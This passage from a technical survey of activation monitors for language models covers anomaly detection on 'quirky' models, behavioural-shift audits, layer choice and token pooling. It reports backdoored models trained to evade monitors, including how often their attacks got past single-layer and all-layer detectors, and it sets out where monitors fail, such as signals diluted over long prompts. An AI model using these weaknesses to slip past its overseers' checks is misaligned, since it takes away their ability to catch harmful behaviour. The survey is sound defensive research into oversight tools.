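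The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the answer. The MLP in layer 8 (the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately) contributed almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream. Patching either direction made the model act as if the names had swapped places. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect the next step, which was the output matrix for the MLP and the three attention heads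 that mainly choose the name for the residual stream.

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
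| Same direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Many such parts can exist because the output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They recommend searching in the residual stream, through which every update to a token's vector must pass, and confirming the result by other means.

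Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network spreads information over many units, and they raise three objections relevant to monitoring.

They first point out that removing the unreadable part would also disqualify $h_3$, the only unit that carries the signal in the toy network. The readable part of $h_3$ is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. This happens only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full 5, but so does rescaling the readable part of the misleading direction. Either way, the check doesn't distinguish $h_3$ from the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves concede that the distinction is artificial there,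 because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the fall in preference. If a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference falls by about 50%, although the answer stays the same. They read the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing half the preference is a lot for one component, because three such components together would reliably switch the answer.

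The last objection is that Makelov and colleagues drew causal conclusions partly from how activations are distributed, even though activations can correlate strongly with a concept while having little or no effect on predictions. The objection applies fully to an activation monitor, which observes only distributions.

The dispute hardly affects the practical choice, since both groups would have an operator monitor the residual stream. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, patching the best direction in the residual stream after the same layer gave the intended answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP.

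### A hard case for relevance

Mallen and colleagues' detectors could reach a perfect score by recognising a name, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly for 16 "Alice-like" names and by a faulty rule for 16 "Bob-like" names. The rules are plausible mistakes. For example, the addition rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and the sentiment rule calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

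The detectors learned what was normal from a trusted set that contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with correct answers and four Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter of the questions and 24 new names, half Alice-like and half Bob-like. Even normal test cases therefore differed from the trusted set in both difficulty and name. To do well, a detector had to rank a change in the method of answering above these benign shifts.

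Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of feature:

- Activations came from the residual stream.
- Attribution features estimated how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average.
- Probe-shift features estimated how far similar interventions would reduce the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the model's answers.

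Each test case's score is either its Mahalanobis distance or its local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. The table gives average AUROC across the datasets.

| Features | Mistral, outlier factor | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.846 | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.741 |
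| Attribution | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.730 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.737 | 0.652 |

On Llama, SAE features reached 0.729 to 0.737. A normalising flow, a network that maps activations invertibly to a simple distribution, reached 0.737 when scored by Mahalanobis distance in the new space, but only 0.581 when scored by probability density. On Mistral, a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements reached 0.642, and a method that rephrased the prompt and measured how much the answer changed reached 0.506.

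One method did much better on Mistral because it used the unlabelled test set as a whole. This "quantum entropy" score whitens the test activations with the trusted covariance, finds the direction in which the whitened activations vary most, and gives extra weight to distance along it. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Because the method needs a batch of test inputs, a monitor that must score each input as it arrives cannot use it.

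#### Near-perfect and near-chance results

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. The next table covers detectors that used only trusted cases and combined their scores across layers. The best result is the highest AUROC among these detectors, chosen with hindsight.

| Dataset | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
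| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
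| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Some of the low scores are weak evidence about how well the detectors work. On hemispheres, science questions and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another), Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was no anomaly to find. The shift between the easy and hard science questions was also bigger than the experimenters intended, because over 99% of the right answers were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones.

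City populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did change its behaviour on both and the detectors still did little better than chance. For sentiment, Mistral's activations had retained the difference, since the quantum entropy score reached 0.975 on them when it combined all layers. The local outlier factor, which used only trusted cases, reached 0.658 on the same activations because it could not distinguish the differences that mattered from the many others.

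On modular addition with Mistral, detection was nearly perfect even though the model's answers barely depended on the name. The detectors had probably found the model's internal distinction between the two groups of names. An operator would count most of those detections as false alarms.

Another result suggests that the detectors responded to something other than bad answers. The faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the rule gave the right answer and 0.790 where it gave the wrong one. This suits a monitor meant to catch a change in how a model reasons before that change does any damage, but it also means that an alarm is not evidence that the answer is wrong.

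#### Names and difficulty

Adding names improved detection only on modular addition. On the other datasets it didn't help, and in many cases it made detection much worse. This comparison used the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations throughout, so a change of method can't explain the loss. EleutherAI, the research group behind both quirky-model studies, also re-ran the original probe-based detector with varied names. A good probe for the right answer should be unaffected by the name in the prompt, but this detector lost accuracy too, so some of its original 0.95 came from recognising "Alice" and "Bob".

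Difficulty shifted the activations as well. In EleutherAI's plot of Mistral's layer 16 activations for the city-population questions, the first principal component separated the two ways of answering, and the second separated the easy trusted questions from hard questions that the model answered normally. A two-sample test on these two components would raise an alarm whenever users began asking about smaller towns. This problem doesn't show up in AUROC, which compares hard anomalous cases only with hard normal ones. If all the hard questions lie far from the reference sample, a detector can rank every anomalous case above every normal one even though all of them exceed a threshold set on easy questions. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

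#### One layer or all of them

Johnston and colleagues computed a score at each layer and also combined the scores across layers.

| Model and dataset | Features and score | Average single layer | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, addition | Activations, outlier factor | 0.855 | 0.999 |
| Mistral, city populations | Activations, outlier factor | 0.864 | 0.987 |
| Mistral, language inference | Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.543 | 0.908 |
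| Mistral, sentiment | Attribution, outlier factor | 0.480 | 0.432 |
| Llama, science questions | Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.419 | 0.365 |
| Llama, sentiment | Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.441 | 0.322 |

Combining layers improved the result when most of them tended to rank harmful changes above benign ones, presumably because their errors partly cancelled, and worsened it when most tended to do the reverse. In the last row, layer 31 alone reached 0.809, but identifying it would have required labelled anomalies. Combining layers is the safer default for an operator who has none, though it does not protect against a space that ranks benign changes above harmful ones.

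### Activations and attribution

When Johnston and colleagues compared AUROCs across datasets and layers, detectors that looked quite different succeeded and failed on the same problems. AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor on activations, and at 0.99 with those for a detector that counted SAE features never active in the trusted set. These correlations compare overall performance, so two detectors could in principle match this closely and still flag different inputs.

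This is probably because all three depend on how far apart the two groups of activations lie. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the groups' averages, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Changing the score or rewriting the activations as SAE features does little to separate groups that already overlap.

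The correlation fell to 0.60 between activation detectors and those built on attribution. Attribution uses a first-order estimate of an ablation's effect. If an attention head's output is $a$, its average is $\bar a$, and $L$ is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ is

$$\Delta L\approx(\nabla_a L)^\top(\bar a-a).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a L$ measures how sensitive the answer is to changes in $a$ along each direction. Even a large difference contributes nothing if later layers ignore its direction, while a small difference along an influential direction can contribute a lot. In the toy network, attribution would give zero weight to $h_1$. Attribution therefore makes the monitored space reflect what the model uses, but it requires a backward pass through the model and a decision about which output matters.

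Attribution detectors did worse overall, but for several combinations of model, dataset and layer, they did modestly better than activation detectors, which were at chance. The reverse was much rarer. On language inference with Mistral, the outlier factor combined over all layers scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations.

Simple combinations of activations and attribution did worse than activations alone in EleutherAI's Mistral experiments. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 with activations and 0.805 with attribution. Joining the two sets of features gave 0.850, and averaging their scores gave 0.843. When one detector is at chance on a task, averaging mostly weakens the other's signal, so separate alarms might make better use of the differences between detectors.

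### Testing for harm instead of change

Some statistical tests try to ensure relevance directly by raising an alarm only when a shift is harmful. Each requires something that a plain two-sample test doesn't.

D-SOS, the method in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022), requires a definition of "worse". It reduces each observation to an outlier score and compares the share of new and reference observations above each threshold, with more weight on the high thresholds. It raises an alarm only if the new batch contains more outliers than expected from the reference sample, so a batch with fewer outliers passes. The user can base the score on rarity, prediction error or the uncertainty of a prediction, and this choice can change the result. In a small dataset of iris flowers, two species overlap in a densely populated region. A batch from the dense regions passed the test based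 on rarity, but the test based on prediction error gave some evidence of an adverse shift. For a language model, the equivalent danger would be a harmful request in ordinary words.

Detectron, the method in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), needs no such score and no labels for the new data. It trains extra classifiers to agree with the original on trusted inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If the new inputs resemble the trusted ones, it is hard for the extra classifiers to do both. If they can do both easily, the trusted data don't determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the original classifier may be unreliable on them. According to *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), the method needs little tuning and works best with fewer than 100 samples.

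Detectron requires repeatedly training extra classifiers, and the monitored model must give clear-cut answers for them to disagree with. It also assumes that only the inputs have changed. If someone has fine-tuned the model to deceive, the extra classifiers would learn to agree or disagree with the deceptive model, so the test would have no honest standard to compare that model with.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, keep that standard by storing the original model. They send the same prompts to the original and the current model, and an automatic scorer rates every response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The auditor also sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for differences too small to matter. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the difference is within that tolerance:

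1. Start with a wealth of $W_0=1$.
2. Score the two responses to a new prompt, which gives $b_t$ for the original model and $b'_t$ for the current one.
3. Update the wealth with a small network $\phi$, trained on earlier scores to tell the models apart:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20, for a 5% false-alarm rate. Otherwise, retrain $\phi$ and continue.

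If the average of $\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^\varepsilon$, which never exceeds 1. The wealth then does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With no tolerance, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 samples. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on unrelated tasks also made it more toxic. The most toxic version had been trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was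 more toxic than the versions deliberately trained to refuse less. A monitor that treated every fine-tune for harmless purposes as a benign shift would have missed this increase in toxicity.

They set the tolerance by measuring a change they considered acceptable. For toxicity, one choice was 0.0038, the distance between outputs from the same model under different sampling settings. For translation, it was 0.0072, the distance between answers with and without worked examples in the prompt. With that tolerance, the test detected the change to a much better translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples. An activation monitor could use a tolerance set in a similar way, for example from the distance produced by a benign fine-tune of the same size. But distance in activation space measures the size of a change, so a large change of topic could exceed the tolerance while a small increase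 in deception stayed within it.

Operators can also use the behavioural test to measure faithfulness, by creating a set of fine-tuned models, auditing the behaviour of each, and counting how often alarms in a proposed space coincide with a real change. This only works for behaviour that ordinary prompts will elicit and a scorer can recognise. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, and that deception and deliberate underperformance are hard to score from a prompt and its answer. For those behaviours, an operator would have to build models with a known trigger or lie, as the quirky-model experiments did, and hope that the result carries over to models that acquired the behaviour another way.

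## Which layer and token position to read

Monitoring starts with choosing which layers and token positions to record, before any projection or rescaling. This choice can hide a shift just as a projection can, and the best choice depends on the model and the kind of failure.

### What changes with depth

A token's vector at first depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens, so the vectors gradually represent phrases, topics and intentions. The model multiplies the last layer's vector by a matrix to score every possible next token, so the last layers have to prepare that prediction. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the same progression in time series models, where anomaly detection worked best using layer 16.

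A monitor of early layers will respond mostly to vocabulary, spelling and language. It may catch an attack that uses strange strings of characters, but it will also raise alarms when users switch from English to Spanish. Middle layers are better for detecting a change in what users want. Late layers reflect what the model is about to write, so a monitor there can also respond to harmless changes in the output, such as more tables.

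With fixed weights, the activations of all tokens at one layer completely determine those at the next:

$$H_{\ell+1}=F_\ell(H_\ell).$$

Applying the same function to two identical distributions gives identical distributions, so a late layer can't introduce a shift that is absent from the inputs. But a shift that is present in the inputs can disappear by a late layer. For example, two phrasings of the same question differ at layer 1 but may produce almost the same vectors at layer 25.

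A shift can still become visible only at a late layer. Many monitors read a single token position, and attention can move a difference to that position from elsewhere in the prompt. For example, chat prompts often end with the same formatting token, whose vector contains no information about the rest of the prompt until attention adds some. Layers can also amplify a difference that was too small to detect in earlier layers. If fine-tuning changes the weights, $F_\ell$ itself changes, so on fixed prompts the shift begins at the first edited layer.

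### Linguistic anomalies in BERT and its relatives

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three early language models with 12 layers each. At every layer, they fitted a Gaussian to the token activations from 1,000 ordinary sentences, then scored new sentences by summing their tokens' negative log-densities. A token's negative log-density is half its squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. They compared the scores of normal sentences with those of anomalous ones that usually differed by one word. The table shows the general pattern in RoBERTa.

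| Anomaly | Example | Where scores rose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word form | "The cats won't eating the food" | From layers 3–4 |
| Wrong kind of meaning | "The cats won't bake the food" | From about layer 9 |
| Implausible event | "The customer served the waitress" | At no layer |

The pattern has exceptions. One set of meaning anomalies raised scores in RoBERTa's early layers, and only wrong word forms raised scores in BERT and XLNet. In all three models, scores at the lower layers closely tracked how rare a word was, so a monitor there would flag unusual vocabulary. Accuracy on a benchmark of grammatical errors peaked at layer 9 in BERT, 11 in RoBERTa and 6 in XLNet, and dropped sharply at the last layer.

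The results for implausible events are the most worrying for a monitor, because the model had information that distance from normal activations didn't reveal. In one set of sentences, such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", RoBERTa gave the normal version a higher probability 93.9% of the time. The activation score identified the normal version 48.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

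### Attacks at different depths

Newer work finds a similar dependence on depth for attacks. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, studied four chat models. For the last token of each prompt, they computed the difference between adjacent layers,

$$\delta_\ell=h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell,$$

which is what one layer adds to the residual stream. Using 200 clean examples, they standardised each coordinate of $\delta_\ell$ and took the length of the result as the layer's anomaly score. The table gives the average AUROC for 14 planted backdoors per model, with each model's layers split into thirds.

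| Model | Early | Middle | Late | Backdoors best detected in the late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 4 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 11 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 10 of 14 |

The best single layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from 3 to 45. Jailbreaks stood out most at layers 0 to 5, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model is processing) at layers 9 to 25. Min and colleagues call the evidence for these bands preliminary.

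Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a different best depth for detecting harmful prompts. They applied the model's output matrix to intermediate activations, which gives a rough next-token prediction at each layer, and measured how uncertain that prediction was at every token. They scored each prompt by the tendency of this uncertainty to rise or fall along the prompt. The score worked best at roughly 50% to 85% of the model's depth. Between about 69% depth and the final layer, its average AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.72 in Llama and from 0.80 to 0.46 in Gemma, but barely changed in Qwen.

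These findings are compatible because the prompts and scores differ. Min and colleagues' jailbreaks wrap requests in unusual wording, while Nikolenko and colleagues used mostly plain harmful requests. The best layer also depends on the score, since average uncertainty was most informative at the final layer. Neither result guarantees that a score will detect the relevant shift. When Nikolenko and colleagues used safe prompts that resembled harmful ones, the AUROC of one of their best scores fell from 0.76–0.94 to 0.35–0.44.

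How much the choice of layer matters depends on the model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports nearly constant detection across layers in three model families. In Qwen2.5, however, detectors that project onto a direction scored below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, while layer 22 of the chat version reached 0.975.

### Combining layers

Min and colleagues combine scores from all layers instead of choosing one layer. They standardise each layer's score, because the scales differ, and then compute a Mahalanobis distance across layers. With this detector, backdoor attacks succeeded 0.7% to 4.2% of the time on average, excluding two models that misbehaved even without the trigger. The false-alarm rate was 12.5% to 15.7%, above the 10% target.

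When backdoors were trained to evade detection, a monitor that read a single layer let 35.0% to 98.5% of attacks through. A monitor that read all layers stopped every attack under moderate evasion pressure, but under the strongest pressure, one type of attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. Combining layers can also dilute a good signal. One backdoor in Qwen2.5 14B succeeded against the all-layer monitor 10% of the time, even though one layer alone detected it with an AUROC of 0.989.

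In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) used labelled safe and unsafe prompts to fit three kinds of boundary at each layer of nine models. They then summarised, across all layers, how far the last token's activation lay to either side of these boundaries. This gave an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. The gain was more useful at a 3% false-alarm rate, where the method caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts.

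Combining the scores of linear probes from every layer did about as well, at 0.954. Combining projections onto the difference between class averages reached only 0.911, so using more layers does not make up for a weaker score at each one. Changes from layer to layer added little to the AUROC, whereas Min and colleagues based their detector entirely on them. Sim and Park used labelled unsafe prompts, so their result doesn't show which approach is better without labels. The quirky-model experiments showed that combining layers without labels can make detection worse.

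### Models with no readable layer

No choice of layer helps if the model's activations don't retain the signal. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token. Much of what such a probe picks up is the model's output confidence, so Carmichael measured the rank correlation that remained after controlling for confidence and activation norm, and treated the signal as undetectable if that correlation was 0.15 or below.

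In Pythia, a family of models trained with the same recipe, the three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored 0.10 to 0.11, even at the selected layer. The other six scored 0.21 to 0.38. More flexible probes did not recover the signal, although it had been present earlier in training. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.31 after 1,000 training steps but only 0.11 at the end, even though it kept getting better at predicting text.

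It is unclear which design choice matters, because no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads. Training also plays a part, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09 and Mistral 7B scored 0.31 despite having the same numbers of layers, heads and coordinates.

The missing signal concerns only prediction errors. Sim and Park's method still separated safe from unsafe prompts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with an AUROC of 0.961. An operator therefore has to check each model for the signal the monitor needs.

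### Why raw MMD values mislead

One possible way to choose a layer is to pick the one with the largest MMD after a known change. *Hopscotch* reports MMD values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after attention blocks are removed, with and without the rescaling meant to compensate.

| Layer | 4 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks removed | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
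| Removed and rescaled | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the value for layer 28 is more than twice the value for layer 19. Layer 28 may have changed that much more, since the effects of several removed blocks can accumulate, but a difference in scale or effective dimension could produce the same pattern. The paper's main text doesn't specify the kernel or the bandwidth.

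In the earlier example, a shift of 1 noise unit in 4,096 dimensions gave a squared MMD of 0.00009 with a bandwidth of 64. If a later layer contained the same activations multiplied by three, the two batches would be exactly as different as before, but the squared MMD at that bandwidth would fall to about 0.0000003. With a bandwidth of 640, tripling the activations would instead raise it about eightfold.

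Setting the bandwidth separately at each layer removes the effect of scale but not of dimension, because the squared MMD shrinks much faster than the signal-to-noise ratio as the dimension grows. Planting the same change at every layer and comparing the test's power is fairer than comparing squared MMD values.

Comparisons within one layer are safer than comparisons across layers, provided the kernel and bandwidth stay the same. Rescaling reduced the MMD from 0.62 to 0.40 at layer 28 but hardly changed it at layer 4.

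### Token position and pooling

A prompt has one activation per token, so a monitor has to pick a position or pool several into one value. Let $s_t=w^{\top}x_t$ be the score of token $t$ along a direction $w$. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several common rules:

- The last token's score.
- The mean of all scores.
- The maximum score.
- The highest mean over any window of a fixed length.
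- A weighted average whose weights the probe learns, known as attention pooling.

The last token's activations can include information from the whole prompt, but only what attention carries to that position. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that pooling across positions can recover information that no single position retains. In most language models, the first token's activations contain no information from later tokens, and its massive activations can dominate an average.

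#### Brief signals in long prompts

Averaging weakens a signal that appears in only a few tokens. If a harmful request moves $k$ of a prompt's $T$ activations by $a$, the mean moves by

$$\frac{k}{T}\,a.$$

With $a=10$, a 200-token request moves the mean of a 1,000-token prompt by 2, but moves the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.002. Averaging over more tokens also reduces noise, but it doesn't remove differences between conversations, such as differences in topic. If those differences dominate, doubling the context length halves the shift and roughly quadruples the number of conversations a two-sample test needs to detect it.

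The maximum avoids this dilution but gives benign tokens more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token's score independently exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, the maximum over $T$ tokens exceeds it with probability $1-(1-p)^T$. When $p$ is one in a million, that probability is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, observed both problems at Google DeepMind. They trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and also set the thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on requests embedded in huge amounts of code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

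| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, with a probe trained for attention pooling | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted mean over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The 10-token window worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

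Averages can work well on short texts. Li and colleagues got 83.0% accuracy by adding up token scores and 77.3% by taking the maximum. Their sentences were short, and each anomalous one had a nearly identical normal partner, so most of the noise from other words cancelled. A monitor has no such partner to compare against. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the best rule differed even between related tasks, with the last token working best for detecting environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content.

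A monitor without a known direction could compute an anomaly score for each short window of tokens and keep the highest. This gives one value per conversation, as a permutation test requires. The reference sample should contain conversations of similar length to the monitored ones, or longer conversations will look anomalous merely because they have more windows. Taking the maximum of each coordinate is unsuitable because the result would depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes.

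### Choosing a layer without examples of the failure

An operator looking for unknown failures has no labelled examples for comparing layers. A layer chosen for one kind of failure may also do poorly on another. Mahato and Ren (2026) found this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, which studies OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the robot's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. Mahato and Ren trained probes at three of the model's 32 layers to recognise the steps just before a failure.

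The AUROC was 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. When the camera image jittered instead, the layer-16 probe reached only 0.689. The 0.972 is probably optimistic, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. The probe also averaged 3.32 warnings per episode when the image was normal. Its threshold was the 95th percentile of scores for single steps, and an episode contains many steps.

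Planting several different changes gives a better basis for choosing a layer. An operator could fine-tune copies of the model in known ways, measure the test's power at every layer for each change, and pick the layer where the lowest power is highest. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does something similar to detect false answers, picking the layer with the highest average AUROC on other labelled datasets without using labels from the target dataset. Choosing the layer with one planted change left out, then testing it on that change, would show whether the choice works for changes it wasn't based on. Min and colleagues' backdoors suggest that it often won't, in which case monitoring several layers is safer.

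Steering can show where the model uses a direction. The operator pushes activations along the direction at each layer in turn and observes where behaviour changes most. The pushes should be proportional to the typical length of activations at each layer, or the comparison will mostly reflect differences in scale between layers. A push at an early layer also passes through more later layers, so a large effect there doesn't mean the behaviour normally shows up at that depth. Steering also requires a direction, which usually comes from examples of the behaviour.

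Another approach is to compare trusted samples from different weeks and reject layers where ordinary variation causes alarms. But a layer whose activations never changed would pass this test and still be useless for detecting shift. In Llama 3.2 3B, Carmichael's probes gave nearly identical rankings from different random starting points, with an average correlation of 0.998, but the signal they measured was below the detection floor.

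Simple distance-based rules for choosing layers have a poor record. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) chose layers by how far apart the average activations of different classes were, but on one small model, a random set of layers did as well or better. Avoiding the last layer has more support, as it was never the best layer in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026). A middle layer isn't always best either, since layer 1 or 2 was best in five of that paper's eight combinations of model and bias type.

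### How picking the best layer inflates results

Suppose that 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest measured AUROC will average about 0.78, which is about 0.08 too high. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is usually smaller.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much choosing the layer on the test data raises the best score in models of brain recordings. The increase was 0.034 on average and as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, choosing the layer this way changed whether the chosen layer or the output layer scored higher. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found only a small bias, at most 0.010, when it used a stricter form of cross-validation to check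 its layer-selection method.

Choosing the layer on separate validation data prevents this bias, but the final score can still be misleadingly high. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) took random directions, used labelled validation data to pick the best of 17 layers for each, and then scored them on test data. The average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance. A random direction will be slightly related to the label at some layers by luck, and validation selects the layer where that relation is strongest. Because the relation is real, it persists in the test data. With the same procedure, random directions scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on truthfulness and sentiment.

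Sadhu and colleagues therefore compare their own detector's 0.952 with 0.71. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) makes a less demanding comparison. Its probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested reached its highest AUROC, 0.81, at layer 63, where ten random directions averaged 0.48. The probe's score is the best across all layers, measured on the same 120 items, while the random directions were scored only at layer 63. Scoring each random direction at its own best layer would show how much of the gap came from choosing the best layer.

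## Monitoring along named safety directions

An operator can monitor a handful of directions chosen for their meaning, such as honesty or power-seeking, rather than for their variance. With seven directions, a kernel test needs about 26 activations per batch to detect a shift of 1 noise unit that lies wholly within them, compared with 460 in 4,096 dimensions. By the break-even rule, the seven directions beat the full space if they keep just over 4% of the squared shift. Alarms should also be easier to act on than those from principal components, because an operator who sees a rise along a power-seeking direction has an idea of which behaviour to test next. If users start asking about different topics, activations should barely move along an honesty direction, so benign shifts should cause fewer alarms.

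### Extracting a direction and measuring drift

The usual recipe compares a model's activations when it is told to show a trait with its activations when it is told to show the opposite. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, do it as follows:

1. Write five system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) that ask for the trait, and five that ask for its opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests and another tells it to help regardless of harm.
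2. Pair each system prompt with the same 30 questions and record the activation at the last token of the input, at one layer. This gives 150 activations on each side.
3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

$$d_t=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

Both sides use the same questions, so the questions' topics largely cancel, but the direction can still pick up differences in the wording and tone of the system prompts as well as the trait.

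To measure drift, the operator runs a fixed set of neutral prompts through the original model and the current one. If $\bar h^{(0)}$ and $\bar h^{(k)}$ are the two average activations, the drift along trait $t$ is

$$\Delta s_t=\left(\bar h^{(k)}-\bar h^{(0)}\right)^{\top}d_t.$$

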